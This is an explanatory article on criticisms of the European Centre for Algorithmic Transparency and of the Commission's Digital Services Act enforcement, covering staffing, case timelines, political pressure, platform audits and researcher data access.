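# Criticisms of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and of how the EU enforces the Digital Services Act on algorithms

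## What ECAT does and how the Commission enforces the DSA

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is a research unit of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Its staff study the algorithms that large online platforms use to rank, recommend and remove content, and they give technical help to the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, sets duties for online services on illegal content and transparency. The largest services must also address "systemic risks", which are roughly the harms a service's design or use can do to society at large. ECAT opened in April 2023, four months before the additional duties on the largest services took effect.

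### What the largest platforms must do

The heavier duties fall on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under Article 33 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the Commission designates these services as very large platforms or search engines, and the duties begin four months after it notifies the company. In *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, Magdalena Jóźwiak (2025) counted 17 platforms and two search engines in the first round of designations in April 2023, and 25 services in all by November 2025.

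The core of the regime is a yearly self-assessment. Article 34 obliges a very large platform to identify and analyse the systemic risks that arise from its service, and to do so again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The risks fall into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as free expression, privacy and the rights of the child
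- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being

For each group of risks, the company must consider whether its recommender system, the algorithm that chooses and ranks what a user sees, makes them better or worse. Article 35 requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds. The article lists many possible measures, including testing and changing the recommender system, and the company initially chooses among them.

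These two articles are the most ambitious in the law and the vaguest. Jóźwiak, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory, calls them "far from clear". A platform that carries out no risk assessment is plainly in breach, but if it carries out a weak one, the Commission has to show that the company did not look diligently for risks or did not do enough about them. For a recommender system, this requires data and people who can interpret it.

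Other duties on recommender systems are more concrete. Article 27, which also applies to smaller platforms, requires platforms to explain plainly in their terms and conditions the main parameters that decide what users see, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative weight. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them at any time. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to work out a person's interests or behaviour. A feed in date order would be one example.

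The remaining duties open platforms to outside scrutiny. Article 37 makes each very large platform pay for a yearly audit by an independent firm, which gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Article 39 requires a searchable public repository of advertisements that shows who paid for each one, when it ran, which groups it targeted and how many people it reached. Article 40 lets regulators demand the data they need to check compliance and require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. It also gives researchers vetted by a national authority access to data for studying systemic risks. This access became available only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). Article 42 requires platforms to publish their risk and audit reports. They may cut confidential passages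 from the public version, but the Commission receives the full text.

### Who supervises which duty

Article 56 divides supervision between the Commission and the member states. The Commission alone supervises the duties in Articles 33 to 43, which apply only to very large platforms. These duties cover risk assessment and mitigation, audits, a recommender option that does not use profiling, the advertising repository and data access, although national authorities vet individual researchers.

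Some duties apply to both very large services and smaller ones, such as explaining a recommender system under Article 27 or protecting minors under Article 28. The Commission can enforce these duties against very large services. National authorities in the country where the company has its main EU establishment can too, unless the Commission has opened a case on the same infringement. For smaller platforms, those national authorities are in charge. Every member state has a lead authority, the Digital Services Coordinator, and the coordinators together form the European Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission.

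Jóźwiak traces the centralised design to experience with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, whose enforcement suffered from fragmentation and inertia. Under this design, no national regulator can step in if the Commission does not act on systemic risk.

### ECAT's place in the Commission

The Commission had little experience of inspecting recommender systems, and Article 64 required it to develop expertise, which it did partly through ECAT. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, inaugurated the unit in Seville on 18 April 2023, according to the European Commission's *DSA enforcement* (2023). The Law Society Gazette's *Algorithmic transparency unit ups tech oversight* (2022) reported a plan to base further staff in Brussels and in Ispra, Italy.

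ECAT's closest partner is DG CONNECT, the Commission department that runs DSA investigations and can send requests to ECAT. Descriptions of their relationship differ slightly. SwissCore's *Big Tech algorithms are now under close observation* described DG CONNECT and the Joint Research Centre as managing ECAT jointly, with 30 to 40 staff planned. The European Commission's current page, *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* (2026), places ECAT inside the Joint Research Centre, "working in close collaboration" with DG CONNECT.

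That page gives ECAT two tasks. The first is to support enforcement by inspecting algorithmic systems, running technical tests to find out how they behave, and advising on how regulators and researchers can get data securely. The launch announcement, *European Commission launches European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency*, says ECAT's specialists also analyse the transparency reports and risk assessments that companies submit. The second task is to research the short- and long-term effects of algorithms and methods for measuring systemic risk. For example, according to the European Commission's *Auditing the Algorithms* (2025), Joint Research Centre staff presented a review of ways to investigate algorithmic risks at a conference in Athens in June 2025.

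ECAT has no enforcement powers of its own. Articles 64 to 83 of the DSA, which cover the supervision of very large platforms, never mention ECAT, and every investigative power in them belongs to the Commission. Sundorph and Pena Fernandez (2024), the latter ECAT's head of unit, write in a Joint Research Centre leaflet that ECAT "contributes scientific and technical expertise" to the Commission's supervisory role. ECAT is itself part of the Commission, where it advises and DG CONNECT runs the investigations. Only the Commission as a body can open a case, find a breach or impose a fine.

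### How a case runs

A case usually starts with a written **request for information** under Article 67. The Commission can send one before it opens formal proceedings, and it can also question third parties, including the platform's auditors. It can make a simple request or issue a binding decision. A company that gives a false or incomplete answer to either risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover, but a company that doesn't answer risks that fine only if the Commission asked by decision. According to Jóźwiak, the first requests went to Meta, TikTok and X in October 2023. ECAT can help by checking the answers and the risk reports for technical gaps.

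**Formal proceedings (Article 66).** If the Commission suspects an infringement, it may open proceedings but does not have to. A national coordinator can ask it to assess a matter under Article 65, but cannot make it open a case. Once the Commission opens proceedings, national authorities lose their power to pursue the same infringement. Opening proceedings does not establish an infringement, but it gives the Commission some additional powers. For example, if users face an urgent risk of serious damage, Article 70 lets the Commission order interim measures based on an initial (prima facie) finding of infringement.

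To gather evidence, the Commission can interview anyone who agrees to it (Article 68). It can also inspect a company's premises, copy records and require explanations of the company's algorithms and data handling (Article 69). If the company resists an inspection, the member state must assist, using its police if necessary. Under Article 72, the Commission can also order a company to give access to its databases and algorithms, explain them and retain documents, and it can appoint outside experts.

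ECAT has most to offer here. Article 69 admits "officials and other accompanying persons authorised by the Commission" to an inspection, which could include ECAT's data scientists, and they can also test a system once the Commission has obtained access. In practice the Commission also relies on less formal means, such as "regulatory dialogues" with platforms, which the enforcement articles do not mention. Henna Virkkunen (2025), the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, listed these dialogues alongside information requests and retention orders when answering a member of the European Parliament in *Parliamentary question*.

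Under Article 73, before the Commission can decide that a platform is in breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what it thinks the company should do. A recent example is *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026). In proceedings opened in April 2024, the Commission provisionally concluded that Meta had neither properly assessed nor properly reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It cited public evidence, Meta's replies to its questions, and complaints received through the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators. ECAT is not among the sources listed, though its staff may still have worked on the case.

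Under Article 79, the platform gets at least 14 days to respond in writing, and it may see the Commission's file under negotiated terms that protect business secrets. The Commission may base its decision only on objections the platform had a chance to answer. The platform cannot see internal Commission documents, except where the Commission needs to disclose them to prove the infringement. ECAT is part of the Commission, so this rule could well cover its working papers. The European Board for Digital Services gives its view during the same period.

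**Commitments (Article 71).** At any point in the proceedings, a platform may offer to change its practices. If the Commission is satisfied, it makes these commitments binding and closes the case without a fine. Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, University of London, calls this "in effect, a settlement". The Commission accepted commitments from Meta in the same week as the scam findings, as EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) reported on 30 November. Meta promised Facebook and Instagram users easier ways to report posts and complain about moderation, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Commission can reopen a case if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information. If a commitment concerns an algorithm,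 ECAT could test whether the change works.

**Non-compliance decision (Articles 73 to 76).** Otherwise the Commission either closes the investigation or formally finds a breach and orders the company to end it. If the company acted intentionally or negligently, the Commission may also fine it up to 6% of its total worldwide annual turnover. The size of the fine depends on the breach's gravity, duration and recurrence. If the company breached duties that apply only to very large platforms, it must also draw up an action plan and have an auditor check it.

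A company that still does not comply faces a further penalty for each day of delay. Article 76 is awkwardly worded, but the limit seems to be 5% of *average daily* turnover, as in Article 52, the parallel rule for national authorities. Peers reads it as up to 5% of annual turnover per day, which would add up to a year's turnover in 20 days. Blocking a service is a last resort that requires a national court and an infringement involving a criminal offence that threatens people's life or safety.

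**Review in court (Article 81).** The DSA gives the power of review to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A platform first brings its challenge to the General Court, the lower of its two courts, whose ruling may then be appealed on points of law. The judges have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. If the Commission has relied on a technical test by ECAT, the platform can dispute the test in court.

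Articles 65 to 83 of the DSA set no deadline for ending proceedings, for moving from the opening of a case to preliminary findings, or for moving from the platform's reply to a decision. By contrast, national authorities that investigate jointly have three months under Article 60 unless they agree otherwise, and the Commission has one month to judge an action plan after the Board gives its opinion. The closest thing to an overall limit is in Article 77, under which the power to impose penalties lapses after five years. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years, not counting time in court. If an infringement is continuing, the period begins only when the infringement stops.

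This system has two opposed groups of critics. Researchers who want strong enforcement, including Jóźwiak, say the Commission enforces the law too slowly. Critics on this side also object to limited resources, evidence that comes largely from the platforms, and technical work by ECAT that outsiders cannot check. On the other side, US Republicans, the Trump administration and the platform X say the DSA is censorship and the Commission should not be enforcing it in this way at all.

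## The view that enforcement is too small and too slow

### Staff and money

ECAT was planned as a small team of 30 to 40 people, and FedScoop's *Europe’s fight for AI transparency faces staff and pacing challenges* reports that it had 35 full-time staff by late 2024. They help write the technical questions that the Commission sends to some two dozen very large platforms. The Commission's later cost reports give a sum for ECAT but no headcount.

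Hiring is difficult because technology companies pay more. Clara Helming of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of algorithms, told FedScoop that ECAT's salaries do not attract people from the private sector and that its staff seemed to be former academics. The lack of industry experience probably matters more for investigations than for research. An academic can test a recommender system from outside, but someone who has built one knows better which internal documents to ask for.

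Most of the people who enforce the DSA work elsewhere in the Commission, mainly in DG CONNECT. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives staff numbers and costs for 2024, and the report of the same name (2026) covers 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average staff supervising the largest platforms (full-time equivalents) | about 81 | about 138 |
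| New recruits | 51 | 80 |
| Total cost of DSA work | €50.1 million | €46.1 million |
| Staff costs within that total | €15.2 million | €24.2 million |
| Payment to ECAT | €7 million | €1 million |
| Fees charged to platforms for the following year | €58.2 million | €54.8 million |

The often-repeated figure of 127 DSA staff comes from a Commission spokesperson quoted in April 2025 in *EU Commission ramping up digital platform enforcement* (Kroet, 2025). The Commission was then looking for 60 more people and wanted to reach 200 by the end of the year. *Answer for question E-001868/25* (Virkkunen, 2025) put the target at 202 full-time equivalents. The average of 138 doesn't show whether the Commission reached that target, because it covers the whole year and counts only time spent on the supervisory work that platforms pay for. But the Commission admits that it recruited later than planned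 in both years. Two-thirds of the 138 were contract agents, who cost the Commission about half as much as officials, so it competes with private employers largely through its cheaper posts.

Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) gives a rough estimate that a separate DSA agency would need 200 to 250 people. Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, based this on the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, which expects to have slightly more than 400 staff, half of them in direct supervision, for 40 financial groups. The Commission's target of 200 people was therefore about the size that advocates of a new agency want. The complaint about numbers is strongest for 2024 and 2025, when the Commission was well short of that target.

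The fall in ECAT's payment from €7 million to €1 million is harder to interpret. The Commission gives no reason for it, and payments made in one year may cover work in another, so ECAT did not necessarily do less. Still, in 2025 the Commission spent €3.5 million on nine outside contracts for technical support on subjects including the transparency of recommender systems, ECAT's own speciality.

Lack of money does not explain the shortage of staff. Each year the Commission charges platforms the estimated cost of supervision for the following year, taking account of their user numbers. Kroet explains in *EU Commission gathered €58m in fees for supervising digital platforms* that no provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the preceding financial year. The Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024 for its work in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million on the tasks the fee covers. It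 spent €8.1 million less than forecast on staff and €7.6 million less on other items. It will take the surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027.

Several platforms have challenged the fee in court. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Meta and TikTok. SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees* explains that the Commission had wrongly put its method for counting users in the individual fee decisions, when the DSA required a delegated act, a more formal kind of EU rule. The judges gave the Commission 12 months to correct this and did not make it repay the money in the meantime, according to The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025).

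The Commission has appealed (Brandstätter, 2025, *Meta, TikTok facing EU Commission appeal against supervisory fee court ruling*). At the end of March 2026, eleven fee cases were pending, including two from Google and new ones from Amazon and Zalando. Even so, every platform had paid its 2025 fee on time.

### How long cases take

The table shows the main cases up to early December 2026, with durations rounded to the nearest month.

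| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: verification marks, advertising repository, data access | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 7 + 17 = 24 |
| TikTok: addictive design | February 2024 | February 2026 | No final decision known | 24 to findings |
| TikTok Lite: rewards programme | April 2024 | None | Commitments, August 2024 | Under 4 |
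| AliExpress: illegal products | March 2024 | June 2025 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 15 + 13 = 28 |
| Meta: reporting and complaint tools | April 2024 | October 2025 | Commitments, November 2026 | 18 + 13 = 31 |
| Meta: scam advertisements | April 2024 | December 2026 | Awaiting Meta's reply | 31 to findings |
| Temu: illegal products | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 9 + 10 = 19 |

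In June 2025 the Commission made AliExpress's commitments on some points binding and issued preliminary findings on others. Thirteen months later it fined AliExpress more than four times as much as X. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* dates the Temu fine to 28 May 2026 and attributes it to a poor assessment of the risk from illegal products. The Commission accepted Temu's action plan in October and issued new preliminary findings against the company in November.

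None of the three fines concerns how a social network ranks posts. The closest thing to a final result on addictive design is the TikTok Lite settlement, in which TikTok permanently withdrew a programme that rewarded people for using the app. The main TikTok case is broader and covers infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #7*. Its latest known step is preliminary findings. The Commission has also been investigating X's recommender system since December 2023, and it widened that inquiry more than two years later, in January 2026.

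The scam case against Meta shows how users can be harmed during a long investigation. The European Commission provisionally found that millions of deceptive advertisements had appeared billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures to promote investments. The risk had stayed largely the same through Meta's first four yearly risk assessments, all of which the Commission received. *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*, from the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalls that BEUC had sent in evidence and asked the Commission to speed up.

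### What the wait means

Jóźwiak made the most careful version of the complaint about speed on 26 November 2025. By then the Commission had opened 14 sets of proceedings, all involving possible failures to manage systemic risk. Two had ended in commitments, six had reached preliminary findings, and the Commission had issued no fines. (The Commission's own report gives a total of 19 proceedings by the end of 2025, but the ten it had reported a year earlier plus the four it opened in 2025 also make 14.)

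Jóźwiak criticised the Commission's choice of cases as much as the delay, arguing that it had started with the "low-hanging regulatory fruit". Only AliExpress and Temu had received preliminary findings on systemic risk, and both cases concerned consumer protection, which other EU laws define in some detail. The Commission had not yet said what a platform must do about risks to a vaguer right such as human dignity. Even the findings against X, which raised fairly simple questions of compliance, had led to no penalty after 16 months.

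Part of this is now out of date. The Commission fined X nine days after the article appeared, and fined Temu and AliExpress in 2026. It has also sent social networks preliminary findings on systemic risk, to TikTok over users' physical and mental well-being and to Meta over scams. But Jóźwiak's main point still largely holds. The known fines for poor risk management were for illegal products on online shops, and the Meta findings again concern consumers losing money. It is still unclear how the Commission will judge a feed's effect on elections or free expression.

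The Commission answers that it had to hire staff first and then prepare cases that would survive in court. In January 2025 Virkkunen told the European Parliament that enforcement had to be timely but that the Commission also needed "decisions that stand in court", as Euronews (2025) reported. Electron Libre's *DSA: Henna Virkkunen will not adopt decisions lightly* described this as an attempt to temper national governments' calls for swift action, and noted a promise to double the staff. Jóźwiak accepts that the Commission started almost from scratch. For comparison, the Commission took almost seven years to decide its competition case against Google Shopping.

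The table gives this answer some support. If staffing was the problem, later cases should move faster, and Temu, the last case in the table to open, took the least time to reach a fine, though one case is weak evidence of a trend. The fee judgments also show that the Commission can lose on a point of form.

The answer doesn't explain the X case well. Gathering evidence takes up most of the time before preliminary findings, and the Commission reached that stage in only seven months. It then took another 17 months to reach a decision, longer than in the Temu or AliExpress cases, although the subject was simpler. X had a right to reply and to see the file, but Temu had the same rights. Something else must have added to the delay, and many critics suspect that politics played a part.

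### Whether a political body can police freely

Kai Zenner, who runs the office of a German member of the European Parliament, and Maria Koomen, a democracy and technology analyst, argue in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026) that the Commission has a conflict of interest. It enforces digital law against US companies while it negotiates trade and security with the US government, so Washington can threaten tariffs to get a softer decision. Even without a deal, the Commission may hold back in advance to protect a negotiation. Zenner and Koomen say that companies notice this and come to treat compliance as negotiable.

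Their main examples of political delay come from outside the DSA. In 2025, after US tariff threats, the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a separate competition law for the largest digital companies. Zenner and Koomen also say that the Commission's competition department had a fine over Google Search ready in early 2026, and that President Ursula von der Leyen stepped in personally to postpone it. Küsters also studied the DMA in *Making Enforcement Negotiable?* and found that formal enforcement decisions fell by 37% after Donald Trump's inauguration, although overall activity rose by 18%. These findings are relevant because the Commission enforces both the DMA and the DSA, but they are not evidence that it delayed a DSA case for political reasons.

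The evidence is thinner for the DSA itself. Jóźwiak recounts that anonymous sources expected a penalty against X in the summer of 2025. The EU reached a trade agreement with the US that summer, and the Commission did not penalise X. The Commission repeatedly denied that the DSA was a bargaining chip, and it fined X that December, while the US was still demanding concessions on digital rules.

Jóźwiak's explanation, that cases about illegal products are legally easier, fits the pattern of enforcement better than favouritism towards US companies does. AliExpress and Temu, which have Chinese parent companies, received €750 million in fines between them, while X received €120 million. Caution towards Washington could explain that gap, but TikTok's parent company is also Chinese, and the addictive-design case against TikTok took 24 months just to reach preliminary findings.

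Bruegel is similarly cautious. It sees no evidence so far that the Commission has enforced the DSA wrongly, and notes that improper *inaction* is very hard to prove from outside. Its case for an independent enforcer rests on the risk of political pressure, which could also push the Commission to be too harsh on foreign companies. It illustrates the risk with a simple game. Suppose the EU would gain *B* by enforcing its rules against a US company, and the US would lose. A trade war would cost the EU *D*, which is more than *B*. Because a trade war would hurt the US too, the US would normally not retaliate, and the EU would enforce. But if the US credibly commits to retaliating every time, enforcement leaves the EU with a net loss of *D* − *B*, so the Commission does better by backing down.

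An independent agency would take that choice away from the Commission. The US could then only choose between losing *L* and losing *L* plus the cost of a trade war, and Bruegel expects it to give up retaliating. This is doubtful, because Bruegel has just assumed in its model that the US government retaliates even when it harms itself, and such a government might carry on. It could also put pressure on the EU's lawmakers, who can change the DSA. The independence of Ofcom, the UK regulator, did not prevent US threats over its investigation of X, though Bruegel, which mentions these threats, considers them empty.

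Independence doesn't guarantee speed either. EU law requires national data protection authorities to be independent, yet Zenner and Koomen complain that Ireland's authority has never completed an inquiry into Google. They accept that an enforcer needs more than independence. Their plan includes fixed deadlines for each stage of a case, modelled on new data protection rules that allow 12 to 15 months. All three fines in the table took longer.

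### The plan for a separate agency

*Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) proposes two steps. In the first, the EU would create a forum in 2027 where its bodies for data protection, platforms, AI and competition share information and agree on methods. The Commission would chair it without a vote. The forum would have no binding powers, and Zenner and Koomen do not expect it to close the enforcement gap. It is meant to build the trust and shared methods that an agency would need.

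The second step would come with the EU's 2028–2034 budget. The EU would turn the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages health and digital funding, into a Digital Enforcement Agency. Reusing an existing body would avoid some of the resistance that new EU bodies meet. The agency would investigate and fine companies under the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act, while the Commission would still decide which companies fall under the stricter rules. It would start with 450 to 500 staff, about 350 of them from the Commission's own enforcement teams, and would receive the DSA supervisory fee directly. ECAT would become its in-house source of technical knowledge. The longer paper adds treaty reform as a distant third step.

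Bruegel would start with the DSA alone. It thinks separating DMA enforcement from the Commission's competition work would lose too much shared expertise, and that AI law is still changing too fast. It thinks DSA enforcement faces more political pressure and would lose less from separation.

The main legal obstacle is the **Meroni doctrine**, named after a 1958 judgment of the EU's top court. It lets EU institutions give an outside body clearly defined executive powers, but not wide discretion that amounts to making policy. The court relaxed this in 2014, in a case about the EU's financial markets regulator, and an agency may now exercise some discretion if the law sets precise conditions and courts can review the result. Zenner and Koomen, like Bruegel, also point to the anti-money-laundering authority, which the EU set up in 2024 with power to supervise and fine private companies directly.

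Much of DSA enforcement would probably pass this test, because inspecting a company, auditing it or checking its advertising repository is largely technical. Deciding whether a platform has taken "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against a risk to elections is closer to a policy judgment. The vagueness of the systemic-risk rules therefore makes their enforcement both slow and hard to delegate. Bruegel replies that Commission guidelines are gradually making the duties more specific. It would leave final decisions on broad principles to the Commission, but a political body would then still have influence over the most contested cases. Zenner and Koomen concede that their design reduces the constitutional tension but does not fully remove it.

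The Commission would have to give up powers it wants to keep, and Ireland and Germany have resisted earlier plans for central regulators. If lawmakers did agree, Bruegel expects the agency would take three to four years to set up. The pending TikTok and Meta cases will almost certainly stay with the Commission.

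## The view that the evidence comes from platforms and ECAT's work cannot be checked

A bigger staff or an independent agency would still depend on platforms for much of its evidence. A platform writes its own risk assessment, so it decides which risks to cover and how serious to call them. It selects and pays its auditor. It also holds the data on its recommender system, so investigators have to know what to ask for and judge whether the answer is complete. ECAT should reduce this dependence because its staff can test systems directly, but outsiders see little of that work.

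### How auditors check an algorithm

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the first DSA audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages covering August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three platforms and KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers, who include lawyers and computer scientists, chose three rules that an auditor can't properly check from documents alone:

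- Users must be able to choose between ways of ranking content (Articles 27 and 38).
- Platforms must not show profiling-based advertisements to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors (Article 28).
- Advertisements must not be targeted through profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health or political opinions (Article 26).

| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
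|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of ranking | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Confirmed that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the settings worked throughout the period |
| Advertising to minors | Reported validating YouTube's age classification, but gave no method or accuracy figure | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on protection of minors because of an open Commission case |
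| Sensitive data | Checked that advertisers cannot select sensitive categories | Relied on a contract that makes others responsible for the advertiser's data | Tested a filter that blocks forbidden keywords |

These checks measure different things, so a ranking setting that does nothing would fail the YouTube test but pass the Facebook one. The advertising checks look only for open use of sensitive data, and an advertiser might reach much the same people through permitted categories that correlate with that data.

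Solarova and colleagues noticed that KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its checks, while EY reached positive conclusions from less well-supported claims. But EY wrote three of the four reports, so KPMG may just be the stricter firm. The researchers also read only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests.

Their more basic objection is to the method. The auditors followed a general assurance standard whose techniques come from financial auditing, in which auditors inspect records, interview managers and repeat procedures at a particular moment. This works for an accounting control, which stays the same until someone changes it, but a recommender system keeps learning from new data, so a check may be out of date within weeks. The platform's own explanations can be wrong too. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research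 in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

The case against X is another example. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025), X argued that its auditors had found its advertising repository compliant. But the auditors also reported that they could not get the repository's API to work. Article 39 requires this interface, which lets software query the repository. The Commission refused to take the auditors' positive conclusion at face value.

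Auditors have also avoided subjects that the Commission is investigating. KPMG did this with TikTok's protection of minors, and X's 2025 audit reached no conclusions on the duties covered by the Commission's cases. This keeps them from prejudging a case, but cases often take two years or more, and nobody audits the disputed duties in the meantime.

### Testing with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues, some of whom specialise in this kind of test, want auditors to use simulated accounts as well. The auditor starts with a question and creates accounts that differ in one respect, such as age. Automated programs then use the accounts to search and watch on the live platform, following a script, and record what it shows. The auditor compares the results using a measure chosen in advance.

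Solarova and colleagues use advertising to minors as a worked example. One group of accounts has ages from 14 to 17 and the other from 18 to 25, with the same spread of interests, genders and countries. Each account builds a history of watching videos on a topic such as gaming or fitness, then uses the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditor counts the advertisements related to that topic. If the minors do not see significantly fewer of them than the adults, Solarova and colleagues would conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

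That conclusion is premature. A small test can easily miss a real difference, so a platform would be more likely to fail if the auditor used fewer accounts. An advertisement for a game may also appear because of the video next to it, which requires no profiling. A better test would be to show the same videos to minors' accounts with different histories and see whether the advertisements differ.

The researchers also acknowledge that scripted accounts don't behave much like people, that each platform needs its own software, and that earlier audits of this kind have been hard to replicate. Because a simulated user can't examine a company's staffing or security, they would keep the traditional audit alongside the new one. Even with these flaws, the method would produce evidence that the platform did not prepare itself.

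### What X left out of its risk reports

A platform can also leave a risk out of its report. The clearest example is Grok, the AI chatbot built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users got Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

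Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three yearly risk reports assessed the chatbot Grok. Article 34 covers both a platform's service and its "related systems," and Vergnolle concludes from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that Grok is either part of the service or a related system.

The first omission is easy to excuse because X submitted that report in September 2023, before Grok launched in November. The later ones are harder to explain because X had a duty to assess major new features before launch. According to its decision on X, the European Commission sent the company questions about the spread of AI-generated content in March 2024. It was therefore aware of the general subject almost two years before it opened a case on Grok.

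X did discuss child abuse material in general. In one report, it called this a "highly adversarial area" but judged its controls adequate and classed the material's spread as a "low risk item". The rating seems to describe the risk left after X's safeguards, so it depends on X's own judgment of how well they work. Vergnolle adds that the reports treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling minors' access to X. Those measures do not protect a child who has never used X but appears in someone else's photograph.

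The Commission opened its investigation on 26 January 2026. It covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still open in early December, and no preliminary findings were known. Vergnolle wants the Commission to use the case to define a related system, so that platforms can't choose to leave out integrated services.

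### When the Commission rejects a self-assessment

The Commission can answer that it does not have to accept what platforms write, since it fined Temu for the risk assessment itself. Its main complaint in *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) was that Temu had used general information about online shopping where it needed evidence about its own service. It also found that Temu had failed to assess properly how its recommender system and influencer promotion scheme could spread illegal products.

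To show that Temu underestimated the risk, the Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products from the site. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of a regulated chemical or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. The testers selected the products, so the results don't show how common dangerous goods are across the site. But customs and market surveillance authorities also reported high failure rates in the same categories.

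The Commission took a similar approach to children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram, whom Meta's terms exclude. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (April 2026) calls Meta's risk assessment "incomplete and arbitrary". Meta's account conflicted with evidence from across the EU that roughly 10–12% of children under 13 use one or both services. The Commission drew on Meta's risk reports and internal data and documents, with help from civil society groups and child protection experts.

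It also objected that a child can get an account by entering a false birth date. EY had accepted users' stated ages when it audited Meta's advertising to minors. EY has a partial defence, since Article 28 of the DSA does not oblige platforms to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor. But EY still accepted the same kind of evidence that the Commission later found inadequate for keeping young children out.

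The campaigner Sarah K (2026) argues in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, that the Commission now expects risk assessments to use evidence and to deal with the platform's own systems. The article bases this on the Temu and Meta cases and on preliminary findings against four pornography sites.

Illegal products and underage users are relatively easy to study from outside, though, because testers can buy a charger and researchers can survey children. It is harder to establish how a feed affects its users. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, from November 2026, will therefore be a better test of the Commission's independence. It concerns the "rabbit hole" effect, in which a user who interacts with videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them.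 The findings cover TikTok's risk assessment and its countermeasures. If the Commission reaches a final decision, its explanation of how it measured the effect will matter as much as any fine.

Outside individual cases, regulators still rely partly on the platforms' own accounts. The first EU-wide report on systemic risks, which the Commission presented with the national coordinators, used data from the platforms alongside independent research. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* called the report's conclusions "accommodating" because the report described the risks as serious but the platforms' measures as effective.

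Using risk reports as evidence also poses a problem. X had admitted in its report that its "verified" badges carried certain risks. When the Commission relied on this admission, X objected that doing so would create bad incentives. The Commission replied that it had asked further questions, and that ignoring the reports would turn them into "a mere formality". Both sides have a point. If companies can be fined for what they admit but not for what they omit, they will admit less. The Commission therefore has to penalise omissions too, which makes the Grok case especially important.

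### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 gives outside researchers two ways to get data from platforms. The first is for publicly accessible data, which they request from the platform itself. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and take only what they need to study systemic risks. The second, open since late October 2025, is for non-public data, and the vetted researchers who use it must also belong to a research institution.

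Early applicants to the second route have had little success. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened. Two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The team applied through the Dutch coordinator, and about 80 working days later the Irish coordinator, which is responsible for TikTok, rejected the application on five of seven points. It found, among other things, that the team had not proved its status as vetted researchers or shown well enough that it could keep the data secure.

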